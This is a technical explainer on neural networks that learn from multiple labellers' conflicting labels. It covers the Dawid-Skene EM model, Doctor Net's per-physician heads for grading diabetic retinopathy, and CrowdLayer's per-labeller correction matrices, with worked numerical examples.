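# Multi-head annotator models: one output per labeller on a shared network, and what they capture of disagreement

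## Labels from many people and two ways to model each labeller

A multi-head annotator model is a neural network that learns from several people's labels at once and has a separate output for each person. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled by hand, such as scans that a radiologist has marked as malignant or benign, or posts that a crowd worker has marked as hateful or harmless. Projects often ask several people to label the same example because any one of them may be wrong, and their labels often conflict. The usual remedy is to settle on one label per example before training and discard the record of who chose which label. Multi-head models keep that record, and researchers use them to get a better classifier than a simple vote would give and to predict how particular people will disagree.

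### The table of labels

The data form a table with a row for each example and a column for each labeller, the person who assigns the labels. The model's only information about a labeller is an identity number. Most cells are empty, since hardly anybody labels every example. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) uses a table of 800 sentence pairs and 164 labellers, who had to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. Each pair has ten labels, so 94% of the cells are empty. One person labelled all 800 pairs, but the average is about 49. The Gab Hate Corpus, one of the datasets studied in *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021), has 27,665 social-media posts and about three labels per post. Even with only 18 labellers, about 83% of its cells are empty.

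The majority vote replaces the labels in a row with the most frequent one. It takes little computation and removes some errors. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes that already had correct labels. Three workers labelled each image. A single worker's label was wrong on about 18% of the images, while the majority vote was wrong on 9.03%.

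That is slightly worse than independent mistakes would give. If three workers each mislabelled a random 17.7% of the images, at least two of them would be wrong on about 8.3% of the images, and the vote can only go wrong on those. So the mistakes must be concentrated in particular images or classes. Some of them are concentrated in truck and automobile, which workers swapped roughly 25 to 30% of the time, far more often than they swapped other pairs.

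A soft label keeps more of the row by recording the share of labellers who chose each class, so two labels for truck and one for automobile become 0.67 and 0.33. Raykar and colleagues point out that training on every label as a separate example is equivalent to training on soft labels. Soft labels preserve the amount of disagreement but not who gave each label, so a careless labeller still counts as much as an expert.

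### The network and its loss

The shared encoder is the part of the network that all labellers have in common. It turns an input $x$ into a feature vector $h$, a list of numbers that summarises the input. BERT-base, the pretrained language model that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues use, yields 768 of them. An output layer then computes one score $a_c$ per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

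$$p_c = \frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_l e^{a_l}}$$

Training also needs a penalty for bad predictions. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the observed label, so the penalty is 0.22 if that probability was 0.8 and 2.30 if it was 0.1. When the target is a soft label, the penalty is the average of minus the log probability over the classes, weighted by each class's share in the soft label.

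When there are several labellers, the network makes a prediction $p^{(j)}$ for each labeller $j$, and the loss sums the penalties over the cells that hold a label:

$$L = \sum_i \sum_{j \in A_i} -\log p^{(j)}(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of people who labelled example $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is the label that person $j$ gave. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), gives this as the usual objective for models with one output layer per labeller. Empty cells add nothing to the objective, so they don't need to be filled in. Each label adjusts both its labeller's output layer and the shared encoder, so the encoder learns from the whole table while each output layer learns from one column.

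### Confusion matrices and the model of Dawid and Skene

People's mistakes tend to have a pattern, and a confusion matrix records it. Each column stands for a true class and holds the probabilities of the labels that the person gives when that class is the right one. Each column sums to one. A made-up labeller of vehicle pictures might have this matrix:

| Label given | True class: automobile | True class: truck | True class: ship |
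|---|---|---|---|
| automobile | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| truck | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| ship | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

This person calls three trucks in ten automobiles and makes the opposite mistake much less often. A single accuracy figure would hide that.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate such matrices when nobody knows the right answers. Their case was patient records, where several doctors take a history from the same patient and write down different things. The model assumes a latent true label $z_i$ behind each example, a single correct class that nobody observes. Class $c$ occurs with some prevalence $\pi_c$. Each labeller then answers with the probabilities in column $c$ of their own matrix $\Theta^{(j)}$, independently of the other labellers. Bayes's rule gives the probability of each class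 once the labels are in:

$$P(z_i = c \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_c \prod_{j \in A_i} \Theta^{(j)}_{y_{ij},\,c}$$

In an example with two equally common classes, two weak labellers, each with an accuracy of 0.6 on either class, choose class 1, and a strong labeller with an accuracy of 0.95 chooses class 2. If the true class is 1, the weak labellers are right and the strong one is wrong, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.009. If the true class is 2, the product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.076. Dividing by the sum gives class 2 a probability of about 0.89, although the majority chose class 1. On a logarithmic scale, this is a weighted vote in which each labeller's weight is the log of the ratio of accuracy to one minus accuracy. The weight is 0.41 for each weak labeller and 2.94 for the strong one, so it would take eight weak labellers to outweigh the strong one.

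The prevalence of a class can matter as much as the labellers' skill. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which the vote again goes to class 1 and the model again gives class 2 a probability of 0.89, but class 2 is four times as common as class 1. If the classes were equally common, the same labels would give class 2 a probability of about 0.66.

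Passonneau and Carpenter also consider a labeller who says class 1 nine times in ten whatever the truth. This labeller has two identical columns, so their labels cancel out of the result. In a two-class task, someone who is always wrong is as informative as someone who is always right, because the model can reverse their answers. This works only while few labellers are adversarial. With too many, the labels alone do not show which side is right.

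The worked example took the labellers' accuracies as given. Normally, estimating them requires the true labels, and inferring the true labels requires the accuracies. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between estimating each from the other until the estimates stabilise.

1. Start with a guess at the true labels, usually the vote shares.
2. Treat the guess as correct and compute the prevalences and each person's matrix. Of the pictures that are probably trucks, what share did this person call automobiles? (This is the maximisation step.)
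3. Put those numbers into Bayes's rule and update the guess for every example. (This is the expectation step.)
4. Go back to step 2.

No round of EM lowers the likelihood of the observed labels. But EM can stop at a local optimum, so practitioners often run it from several starting points.

### Training the classifier and the labeller model together

Dawid and Skene's method infers each example's label using only the labels people gave it, and the classifier is trained afterwards. Raykar and colleagues do both together. They replace the fixed prevalence $\pi_c$ with the classifier's prediction for the example, so the inferred label depends on both the image and the labellers' opinions. The maximisation step then updates the matrices and retrains the classifier, using the current probabilities as soft labels. A probability of 0.8 works like eight copies of the example with label 1 and two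 with label 0.

Joint training gives more weight to a labeller whose answers fit what the classifier has learned from everyone else, even on examples that nobody else labelled. *dopanim* (2024), a benchmark of such methods on animals that look alike, notes that one-stage training can therefore work with a single label per example, where voting would just return that label.

Raykar and colleagues tested the idea on computer-aided diagnosis. They used 2,115 mammogram regions with known biopsy results and simulated two expert radiologists and three weak ones. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which scores how well a classifier ranks malignant cases above benign ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Joint training scored 0.913, compared with 0.882 for a classifier trained on the majority vote and 0.915 for one trained on the biopsy results. In a separate comparison, joint training scored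 0.905, while a two-step version that first inferred the labels and then trained the classifier scored 0.884.

These results probably make the method look better than it is, because the simulated radiologists err in exactly the way the model assumes and the first comparison scores the classifiers on their own training set. A test with real radiologists gives better evidence. Four of them read 75 lesions on breast MRI scans, and in cross-validation joint training scored 0.879, compared with 0.828 for training on the vote and 0.909 for training on the biopsy results. This gain over the vote is larger, but the sample is very small. Raykar and colleagues also concede that neither of the main assumptions quite holds in their field. Some radiologists are better at certain kinds of lesion, and almost everyone spots an advanced cancer, so the labels are not independent even among lesions with the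 same true diagnosis.

### Two places to attach a labeller

In a neural network the labeller model can become a part of the network itself, and there are two natural places for it.

The first is on top of the class probabilities. The network computes one shared set of probabilities $p(x)$ for everybody, and a confusion layer turns them into the expected label of labeller $j$:

$$p^{(j)} = \Theta^{(j)}\, p(x)$$

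Suppose the shared probabilities for a picture are 0.1 automobile, 0.8 truck and 0.1 ship. For the vehicle labeller above, the predicted probability of the label "automobile" is 0.90 × 0.1 + 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.33. The probability is 0.56 for "truck" and 0.11 for "ship". The design keeps Dawid and Skene's latent true label, which the shared probabilities represent. After training, the user discards the labeller layers and keeps the shared classifier. CrowdLayer, which Rodrigues and Pereira (2018) introduced in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, is a model of this type and does not use EM.

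The second place is directly on the features. Here each labeller has a classification head, a small output layer that reads the feature vector:

$$p^{(j)} = \text{softmax}(V^{(j)} h + b^{(j)})$$

Each head in such a network predicts only what one person would say. There are no shared class probabilities and no assumed true label. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built one of their hate-speech models this way. A user who needs a single answer has to derive it from the heads, for instance by taking a vote.

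A head has far more parameters than a confusion layer. With 3 classes, a confusion layer has 3 × 3 = 9 parameters per labeller (6 free ones, if the columns must sum to one), while a head on 768 features has 768 × 3 weights and 3 offsets, or 2,307 parameters. For 164 labellers, the totals are 1,476 and 378,348. A person's 49 labels may be enough to estimate nine parameters roughly, but they are very little evidence for 2,307. A head trained on so few labels depends on the encoder already producing features that make the labels easy to predict. Some models for large crowds therefore give each person only a labeller vector, a short list of learned numbers that feeds one shared output layer.

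The benefit of the extra parameters is clearest with two classes. Let $s$ be the shared probability that a post is hateful. If a labeller flags a share $\alpha$ of the truly hateful posts and a share $\phi$ of the harmless ones, the confusion layer predicts that this person will flag the post with probability $\phi + (\alpha - \phi)s$, which is linear in $s$. Labellers can differ in strictness, but as long as they all flag hateful posts more often than harmless ones, the layer's predictions rank posts in the same order for everyone. The layer models only a fixed habit of mixing up classes, so it cannot represent one person who objects to slurs against immigrants but tolerates insults to believers, alongside another who does the reverse. Two heads can represent that pair because each head's judgement can depend on the content, provided that the encoder's features distinguish the two kinds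 of post.

Assuming that a labeller's error rates depend only on the class is an approximation, even where a right answer clearly exists. Wei and colleagues found that the mistakes in their CIFAR-10 labels depend on the individual image as well as its class. An intermediate approach keeps the latent true label but lets the confusion matrix vary with the input. *Multi-annotator Deep Learning* (2023) compares matrices with one free parameter, a free diagonal, or every entry free, each in a fixed and an input-dependent version. Results were best when a labeller's performance could depend on both the class and the example.

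### Error or difference of view

There are two accounts of why people label the same example differently. In the first, which typically applies to questions such as whether a picture shows a bird, the example has a right answer, and anyone who gives another has made an error through inattention, lack of skill or a misreading of the instructions. In the second, which typically applies to questions such as whether a comment is toxic, several answers are defensible, and people differ because the example is ambiguous or because they hold different views. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, calls this second kind "human label variation" and avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that the views cannot all hold.

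Real tables seem to contain both. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label 500 sentence pairs for whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards the other, and write a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They still supported 88.57% of their own label-and-reason pairs, but Weber-Genzel and colleagues count self-identified errors on 37.6% of the items. Removing the labels that people no longer supported themselves cut the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained.

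Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to test which account fits better. They argue that if there is one shared truth, disagreement should come mostly from hard items, whereas if each person has their own truth, it should depend on who is involved, and certain pairs should consistently side with each other. The variance in who accepted whose reasons was 0.94 for items, 1.16 for the strictness of the judge, 0.23 for particular pairs of people and 0.02 for the person who gave the label. Chew and colleagues read this as favouring individual truths, though they call such results "evidence toward, not a proof of" genuine variation, because two people may also side with each other when they share a bad shortcut. Their reading is also open to doubt because items account for about four times as much variance as pairs do, and there were only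 four people.

A confusion layer models every departure from the shared label as the labeller's error. A head does not, but it does not separate views from errors either. If someone consistently misread the instructions, their head will learn the misreading. Neither design can predict random slips. Xu and Jurgens cite 2025 work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which labellers gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

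## Doctor Net: one head per physician for grading eye disease

Doctor Net is an image classifier with a separate head for each physician who graded its training images. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues at Google Brain built it to grade diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness (*Who Said What*, 2017). A clinic wants one grade per patient, so the separate heads serve only to make that grade more accurate.

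### The photographs and the physicians

Physicians grade a photograph of the back of the eye on a five-point scale: no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The grade can depend on very small signs, and two physicians in this dataset gave the same photograph the same grade only 55.4% of the time. A physician who saw the same photograph again later repeated the earlier grade only 70.7% of the time, so part of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent.

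At least one of 54 ophthalmologists or final-year trainees graded each of the 126,522 training photographs. The 30 physicians who graded 1,000 photographs or more each have their own head, and the other 24 share a single composite head, for a total of 31 heads. The encoder, a standard Inception-v3 image network, produces 2,048 features, so a head for five grades has 10,245 parameters, which is a lot to fit to 1,000 graded photographs. Guan and colleagues set the learning rate of the heads to a tenth of the rate for the rest of the network and added several penalties against overfitting.

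Guan and colleagues tested the network on 3,547 other photographs. Three retina specialists graded all of them and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Guan and colleagues also removed from the training data all grades by anyone who had graded test photographs. This excluded their most expert graders from training, but it meant that the network could not score well by learning the habits of the people who graded the test.

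### Learning the heads, then the weights

The baseline is the same Inception network with one output layer, which learns from the average of the physicians' grades (a soft label). Doctor Net replaces that layer with the 31 heads. The first stage trains the encoder and the heads together on the individual grades. The simplest way to get a single grade is to average the 31 predictions with equal weight.

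The second stage freezes the encoder and the heads and learns how much each head should count. Let $I$ be the set of physicians who graded a photograph, $l_i$ the grade from physician $i$ (as a list with a 1 for the chosen grade and 0 elsewhere), $p_j$ the prediction of head $j$ and $w_j$ its weight. The target $t$ is the average grade of the people who saw the photograph, and the prediction $q$ comes only from the heads of those who did not:

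$$t = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} l_i \qquad\qquad q = \frac{\sum_{j \notin I} w_j\, p_j}{\sum_{j \notin I} w_j}$$

Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy between $t$ and $q$. A softmax keeps them positive and makes them sum to one.

Suppose four physicians have weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first two both graded a photograph moderate. Only the heads of the third and fourth are used, with their weights rescaled to 0.67 and 0.33. If the third head gives "moderate" a probability of 0.8 and the fourth gives it 0.2, the combined probability is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.51. Shifting weight to the third head lowers the penalty. Leaving out the first two heads makes sense because the first stage has already fitted them to these grades. It also means the second stage needs no new data, because each photograph helps set the weights of the physicians who did not grade it.

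Because the weights are learned jointly, a head can receive a high weight without being especially accurate. If two heads are equally accurate but one makes unusual mistakes, that one is more useful in an average because its mistakes are less likely to coincide with the others'. Scoring each physician's reliability separately would not capture this.

Guan and colleagues also let the weights depend on the photograph, since one physician might be better at severe cases or more used to a certain camera. Another layer takes the 2,048 features as input and outputs 31 weights for each photograph, which requires about 63,000 parameters instead of 31. A smaller version first reduces the features to three numbers and needs about a tenth as many parameters.

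Two more variants are meant to correct the physicians' errors instead of weighting their opinions. The first adapts a noise model that Mnih and Hinton devised in 2012 for road maps. Like Dawid and Skene's model, it assumes a latent true grade and a confusion matrix, here 5 × 5. Before training, Guan and colleagues estimated the matrix by comparing each physician's grades with the average opinion and averaging the results over physicians, so all physicians share one matrix. The second variant gives each physician a single accuracy rate and assumes that their errors are spread equally over the other four grades.

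### Error rates

The table gives results on the test photographs, averaged over ten training runs. "Wrong grade" is the share of photographs given the wrong grade out of five. "Wrong referral" is the share misjudged on whether the disease is moderate or worse, the usual threshold for sending a patient to a specialist. The last column is the share of patients with milder or no disease whom the model correctly clears when set to catch 97% of those with moderate or worse disease.

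| Model | Wrong grade (%) | Change from baseline (points) | Wrong referral (%) | Correctly cleared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, averaged grades | 23.83 | | 9.92 | 79.60 |
| Baseline, grades inferred with EM | 23.74 | −0.09 | 10.12 | 79.97 |
| Doctor Net, plain average | 21.86 | −1.97 | 9.75 | 81.81 |
| Doctor Net, shared confusion matrix | 22.76 | −1.07 | 10.24 | 83.61 |
| Doctor Net, learned weights | 20.58 | −3.25 | 9.07 | 82.69 |
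| Doctor Net, weights per photograph | 20.63 | −3.20 | 9.12 | 82.46 |
| Doctor Net, weights per photograph (slim) | 20.83 | −3.00 | 9.23 | 82.46 |

The best model, which has one fixed weight per head, gets about 115 more of the 3,547 photographs right than the baseline. Roughly three fifths of that gain comes from the separate heads alone. Making the weights depend on the photograph doesn't improve accuracy. The error rate is 20.58% with fixed weights and 20.63% with photograph-dependent ones, a difference of about two photographs, so the fixed weights are much simpler but not clearly more accurate. Guan and colleagues suspect that their physicians were too alike in ability and working conditions for the extra flexibility to help.

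Inferring better grades before training hardly helped. The second row uses an EM method that Welinder and Perona published in 2010, which takes each physician's reliability into account, so knowing who is reliable can't be enough. Guan and colleagues argue that the heads succeed because a network that predicts each physician's grade must fit more information per photograph than one that predicts an average, which constrains the encoder more tightly. Consistent with this, their baseline trained on all five grades ranked patients for referral better than one trained only on the yes-or-no referral decision, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.971 against 0.956.

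Some of the gain may come from a change in how much influence each physician has, rather than from richer training targets. The experiment doesn't rule this out. In the baseline, physicians who graded more photographs have more influence. The plain average of heads gives each of the 30 regular physicians a weight of one thirty-first, and the other 24 share the remaining thirty-first.

The shared confusion matrix made the plain average worse at picking the exact grade, and the one-number correction did slightly worse still. But the shared matrix has the best score in the last column. Guan and colleagues tuned every model for the five-grade error, so the referral columns are a less careful comparison. They thought the matrix might be sensitive to differences between the training and validation sets in how common each grade was. About 51% of the training labels were "no retinopathy", compared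 with 73% in the validation set.

All these error rates date from 2017 and come from an image network of that time. They are still useful for comparing designs, because every row uses the same encoder.

### How a network can outperform its labellers

Guan and colleagues tested whether a network trained on poor labels can be more accurate than the people who gave them. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose true labels are known, and replaced a share of the labels with a random wrong digit. They did this once, before training, so each image kept the same label throughout and the network could not average out the errors over several labels for the same image.

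When trained on correct labels, the network misclassified 1.01% of the test digits. The error rate rose to only 2.29% when half of the training labels were wrong, and to 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

This happens because the errors were spread evenly. If 80% of the labels are wrong, an image of a 4 has the label "4" with probability 0.2 and each of the nine other labels with probability 0.089, so the correct label is still the most common. Cross-entropy pushes the network towards the label frequencies among similar images, and if it learns those frequencies without memorising individual labels, its top prediction is correct. The labels become useless only when 90% are wrong, because all ten are then equally common.

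Errors do make each label worth less. With $K$ classes that are equally common and a share $\varepsilon$ of evenly spread errors, the information that one label carries about the truth is

$$\ln K + (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \ln\frac{\varepsilon}{K-1}$$

For ten digits, this is 2.30 for a perfect label, 0.51 if half the labels are wrong and 0.044 if 80% are wrong. By this measure, 60,000 labels with 80% wrong should be worth about 1,150 perfect ones. In practice, about 1,000 perfect labels gave a similar test error, so the estimate is good.

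Physicians' random slips can cancel out in the same way, but their shared habits cannot. If most of them call a certain kind of mild case healthy, "healthy" is the most common label for that kind of photograph, and a network that learns the frequencies perfectly will repeat the mistake. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes a later Google system trained on over 1.6 million retinal photographs. Its agreement with a consensus of retina specialists was 0.84 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Three individual ophthalmologists scored between 0.80 and 0.84, and their majority vote scored 0.87. Any advantage the network had over the physicians was far smaller than the margin on the digits, though the comparison is slightly unfair to the network because it was set to err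 on the side of overgrading.

### Weights can discount a physician but not translate one

A weighted average lies between the predictions that go into it. Suppose one physician grades a step too low, so that on a moderate case their head gives "mild" a probability of 0.9 and "moderate" 0.1. The other heads, averaged together, give each grade a probability of 0.5.

If this physician's head has weight $w$, the average gives "mild" a probability of 0.5 + 0.4$w$. Any positive weight moves the average towards the wrong grade, so the best weight the second stage can learn for this physician is zero.

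Yet the physician's grades are very informative. If they grade 90% of moderate cases as mild, but only 5% of mild cases as mild, then by Bayes's rule a case they call mild is 18 times as likely to be moderate as mild, when the two grades are equally common. Using that evidence requires a full confusion matrix for that physician, which Guan and colleagues did not test. Their shared matrix cannot distinguish a physician who grades too low from one who grades too high, and their one-number correction does not represent the direction of a physician's errors. The poor results of these two variants are therefore little evidence of whether a proper correction for each physician would have helped.

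Another weakness of the second stage is that it rewards agreement with colleagues. A physician who notices signs in a photograph that most others miss will look wrong on that photograph, and training may reduce the weight given to that physician's head.

Krause and colleagues show how common such shared mistakes are. They compared the majority vote of three ophthalmologists with the grades that three retina specialists agreed on after discussion. Of 125 photographs that the specialists graded mild, the ophthalmologists' majority graded 67 healthy and only 38 mild. The most common cause of disagreement, in 69 of 193 cases, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Even the specialists' own vote before discussion missed 11.9% of the cases they later judged moderate or worse. No set of positive weights can recover a grade to which nearly every head assigns a low probability.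 A confusion matrix learned from the same grades would also have difficulty, because those grades contain no sign that the majority is wrong.

### What later medical work kept

Krause and colleagues also used separate outputs, but had one for each source of labels instead of one for each person. Their network predicts one grade as the EyePACS screening centres would give it and another as Google's ophthalmologists would. They also had specialists discuss 3,737 photographs until they agreed on the grades, and used those grades to choose the model's settings. The area under the ROC curve for detecting moderate or worse disease rose from 0.942 for the earlier Google model to 0.986. Sharper images, a newer encoder and far more data also contributed, so the figures don't show how much the separate outputs helped.

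Some recent retinal work does not model the graders. *Task-Agnostic Noisy Label Detection via Standardized Loss Aggregation* (2026) uses 101,423 photographs from JustRAIGS, a glaucoma screening challenge. Two graders judged each photograph, and a specialist settled any disagreement. The method searches the resulting single labels for likely errors. JustRAIGS also asked graders to tick their reasons for a referral. If they disagreed about a reason, the organisers leave that reason out when scoring the photograph.

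Other medical systems track individual readers without giving each one a head. *Learning from multiple readings for axial spondyloarthritis classification of the sacroiliac joints* (Jamaludin, Windsor and colleagues, 2026) uses MRI scans that two experts each read three times. It adapts a method with a confusion layer for each reader, which can do the kind of translation that Doctor Net's weights cannot. The area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across five types of lesion and was highest with consensus labels. Those labels exist only where the readings agreed, which leaves out many of the hard cases.

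*CrowdAttention* (Gil-Gonzalez, Cárdenas-Peña and colleagues, 2025) avoids separate outputs because the number of parameters grows with the number of labellers. It returns to weights that depend on the image, but applies them to the labels during training. It compares each label with the classifier's current prediction, gives more weight to labels that agree with it, and trains the classifier on the weighted average. This saves parameters but has the same limit as Doctor Net, since an average of the given labels cannot contain a grade that nobody gave.

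The models most similar to Doctor Net are now in segmentation, where experts outline a tumour or nodule and the model predicts each expert's outline. Karimijafarbigloo, Khosravi and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation*, list *Who Said What* among the early personalised methods. In their own model, all experts share one decoder, and a small learned prompt for each expert adjusts the features. *Probabilistic Modeling of Multi-rater Medical Image Segmentation for Diversity and Personalization* (2025) criticises earlier personalised methods for tying each image to a single outline per expert, which ignores variation in that expert's own preferences. Doctor Net's heads are less rigid because each outputs probabilities over the five grades, which suits the task because physicians repeat their own grade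 only 70.7% of the time.

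## CrowdLayer: a learned correction for each labeller

CrowdLayer is a network layer that learns, for each labeller, how to convert the classifier's probabilities into that person's label. It can learn that "mild" usually means "moderate" when it comes from the physician who grades one step too low, and train the shared classifier accordingly. Doctor Net could at best give this physician no weight. Rodrigues and Pereira designed CrowdLayer for crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where many workers each label some of the examples for a small payment. As with Doctor Net, the aim is one accurate classifier.

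### Why not simply use EM?

Rodrigues and Pereira started from the joint training of Raykar and colleagues, using a deep network as the classifier. A deep network needs many passes over the data, so they had to choose how often to alternate between the two steps of EM. A small batch has too few labels from any one person to update that person's matrix, but training the network to completion before each update takes far too long. One round of EM per pass usually worked, though the best schedule varied between datasets.

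EM also has to compute a probability for every possible true answer for each example. This is easy with eight classes, but a 20-word sentence in which each word can have one of five tags has about 95 trillion possible answers.

CrowdLayer avoids both problems by making the labeller model another layer of the network. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing how each weight affects the loss, then trains that layer together with the rest.

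### From shared probabilities to one person's label

The network first computes shared class probabilities $s$ with an ordinary softmax. Each labeller $r$ has a square matrix of weights $W_r$, with a row for each label and a column for each class. The layer multiplies $s$ by this matrix to get one activation per label, and a second softmax turns the activations into the predicted probabilities of that person's label:

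$$a_r = W_r\, s \qquad\qquad o_r = \text{softmax}(a_r)$$

As before, the loss is the cross-entropy between $o_r$ and the person's label, and a missing label contributes no gradient. The published code, fmpr's *CrowdLayer*, marks a missing label as −1, and the loss function skips it.

The second softmax distinguishes this design from the plain confusion layer, where $\Theta^{(j)} p(x)$ is already a set of probabilities. The softmax allows the entries of $W_r$ to be any real numbers, so training needs no constraint to keep them between zero and one.

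### The gradient at the shared layer

How a label affects the shared classifier depends on the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$. Write $y_r$ for the person's label as a list with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 elsewhere. If the chosen label is $k$, the loss for this labeller is

$$-\ln o_{r,k} = -a_{r,k} + \ln \sum_l e^{a_{r,l}}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $a_{r,l}$ is the probability $o_{r,l}$, and the first term subtracts 1 for the chosen label. So the gradient at the activations is the prediction minus the label, $o_r - y_r$.

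Raising the shared probability of class $c$ by a small amount raises activation $l$ by $W_{r,lc}$ times that amount. Adding up these effects over the activations, and then over the labellers, gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \sum_r W_r^{\top}\,(o_r - y_r)$$

Rodrigues and Pereira print this formula without the transpose. The transpose makes no difference if $W_r$ is symmetric, but otherwise it is needed, because $W_r$ maps classes to labels and the gradient has to go back from labels to classes.

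A small example shows the correction at work. There are two classes, the shared probabilities are $s = (0.9, 0.1)$, and a labeller who always swaps the classes says "class 2". Suppose the layer has already learned the swap:

$$W_r = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

1. The activations are (0.1, 0.9).
2. The second softmax turns them into the prediction (0.31, 0.69), so the layer expects "class 2".
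3. The label is (0, 1), and prediction minus label is (0.31, −0.31).
4. Multiplying by the transposed matrix swaps the two entries and gives (−0.31, 0.31).

Training moves against the gradient, so this raises the shared classifier's probability of class 1, even though the labeller chose class 2.

Suppose a second, reliable labeller, whose matrix is the identity, labels the same example "class 1". The prediction is (0.69, 0.31) and the gradient is again (−0.31, 0.31). The two labels are opposite, but after the correction their gradients add instead of cancelling.

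For a labeller who answers at random, the correct matrix has two identical columns. The gradient at $s$ then has the same value for both classes, and it becomes zero when passed back through the first softmax. These labels therefore have no influence on the shared classifier, just as in Dawid and Skene's model.

### How the layer learns a swap

The weights have a gradient of their own:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{r,lc}} = (o_{r,l} - y_{r,l})\, s_c$$

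At the start of training, $W_r$ is the identity for every labeller. When the swapping labeller says "class 2" for the example above, the prediction is (0.69, 0.31) and prediction minus label is (0.69, −0.69). In the column for class 1, the gradients are 0.62 for the label "class 1" and −0.62 for the label "class 2", so training lowers the first weight and raises the second. The column for class 2 changes a ninth as much, because the network gives class 2 a low probability here.

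The label also pushes the shared probabilities towards class 2, which is wrong. Each label thus changes both the classifier and the labeller's matrix, and one label isn't enough to tell which of the two was wrong. Other people's labels on similar examples provide the missing evidence. If those labels are mostly class 1, the shared classifier stays close to them, and the swapping labeller's matrix changes to account for the mismatch. The method therefore needs the assumption, which Rodrigues and Pereira state explicitly, that random or adversarial labellers are not the vast majority.

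The two softmaxes also limit the influence of a single surprising label. If a labeller's matrix is the identity and they choose class 1 when the shared probabilities are (0.1, 0.9), the gradient at the network's score for class 1 is about −0.12 with CrowdLayer, compared with −0.9 in an ordinary classifier. The smaller gradient gives some protection against stray errors, but it also makes a confident, wrong classifier slow to correct until the weights have grown.

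### The weights are not probabilities

The identity matrix looks like the confusion matrix of a perfect labeller. In CrowdLayer it stands for a mediocre one. With two classes and complete certainty in the shared layer, $s = (1, 0)$, the prediction for the correct label is only

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} = 0.73$$

In a two-class task, the model cannot give a labeller's label a probability above 0.73 while that labeller's matrix is the identity. Each label therefore adds a penalty of at least 0.31, even if the classifier and the labeller are both always right. With eight classes, the highest possible probability is 0.28 and the lowest penalty is 1.27. Training can lower the penalty further only by making the weights larger. To match a labeller who is right 95% of the time in a two-class task, the two weights in a column have to differ by ln 19, or about 2.94.

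To see how labeller $r$ treats a class, one has to apply the softmax to that class's column of $W_r$, which gives the predicted probability of each label when the shared layer is certain of the class. Adding the same number to every weight in a column does not change the result, so only the differences within the column matter. The Python library scikit-activeml applies this softmax in its source code for the layer before estimating how often each labeller is right.

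When the shared layer is unsure, even the converted matrix behaves differently from a confusion matrix. Take the vehicle labeller from the first section again, and the picture with shared probabilities of 0.1 automobile, 0.8 truck and 0.1 ship. CrowdLayer can match the labeller's confusion matrix by using the logarithm of each entry as a weight. But its activations then average the logarithms, which amounts to taking a geometric mean of the columns instead of an ordinary one:

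| Predicted label | Confusion layer | CrowdLayer |
|---|---|---|
| automobile | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| truck | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| ship | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The biggest difference is for "ship". This person hardly ever calls an automobile or a truck a ship, and those two small probabilities lower the geometric mean.

Descriptions of the method often don't mention this difference. The peerannot documentation page *Crowdlayer* gives the formula with both softmaxes but calls the matrices "local confusions". Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *crowd-hpo*, listing CrowdLayer among noise adaptation layers, separately from methods that use confusion matrices.

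### Starting from the identity and removing the layer

*Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels* (Sukhbaatar, Bruna and colleagues, 2014) had earlier used a single noise layer for all labels, regardless of who gave them. The layer's weights had to remain probabilities, so each training step was followed by moving them back to the nearest valid matrix. On photographs of house numbers with artificially corrupted labels, an ordinary network worked with up to 30% wrong labels, and adding the noise layer raised that limit to 70%.

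Sukhbaatar and colleagues also identified the main problem with such layers, which is that the training labels constrain only the combined effect of the classifier and the noise layer. A flexible classifier can learn all the labelling mistakes itself while the noise layer stays at the identity, or the mistakes can be split between the two in infinitely many ways. To shift the mistakes from the classifier to the noise layer, the researchers held that layer at the identity for the first few passes and then used a penalty on large weights to push it away from the identity.

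Rodrigues and Pereira also start from the identity, but let the matrices change from the first step. They decided against a penalty to keep the matrices close to the identity, because it would limit the correction for a strongly biased labeller. In their experiments, the identity start alone worked best.

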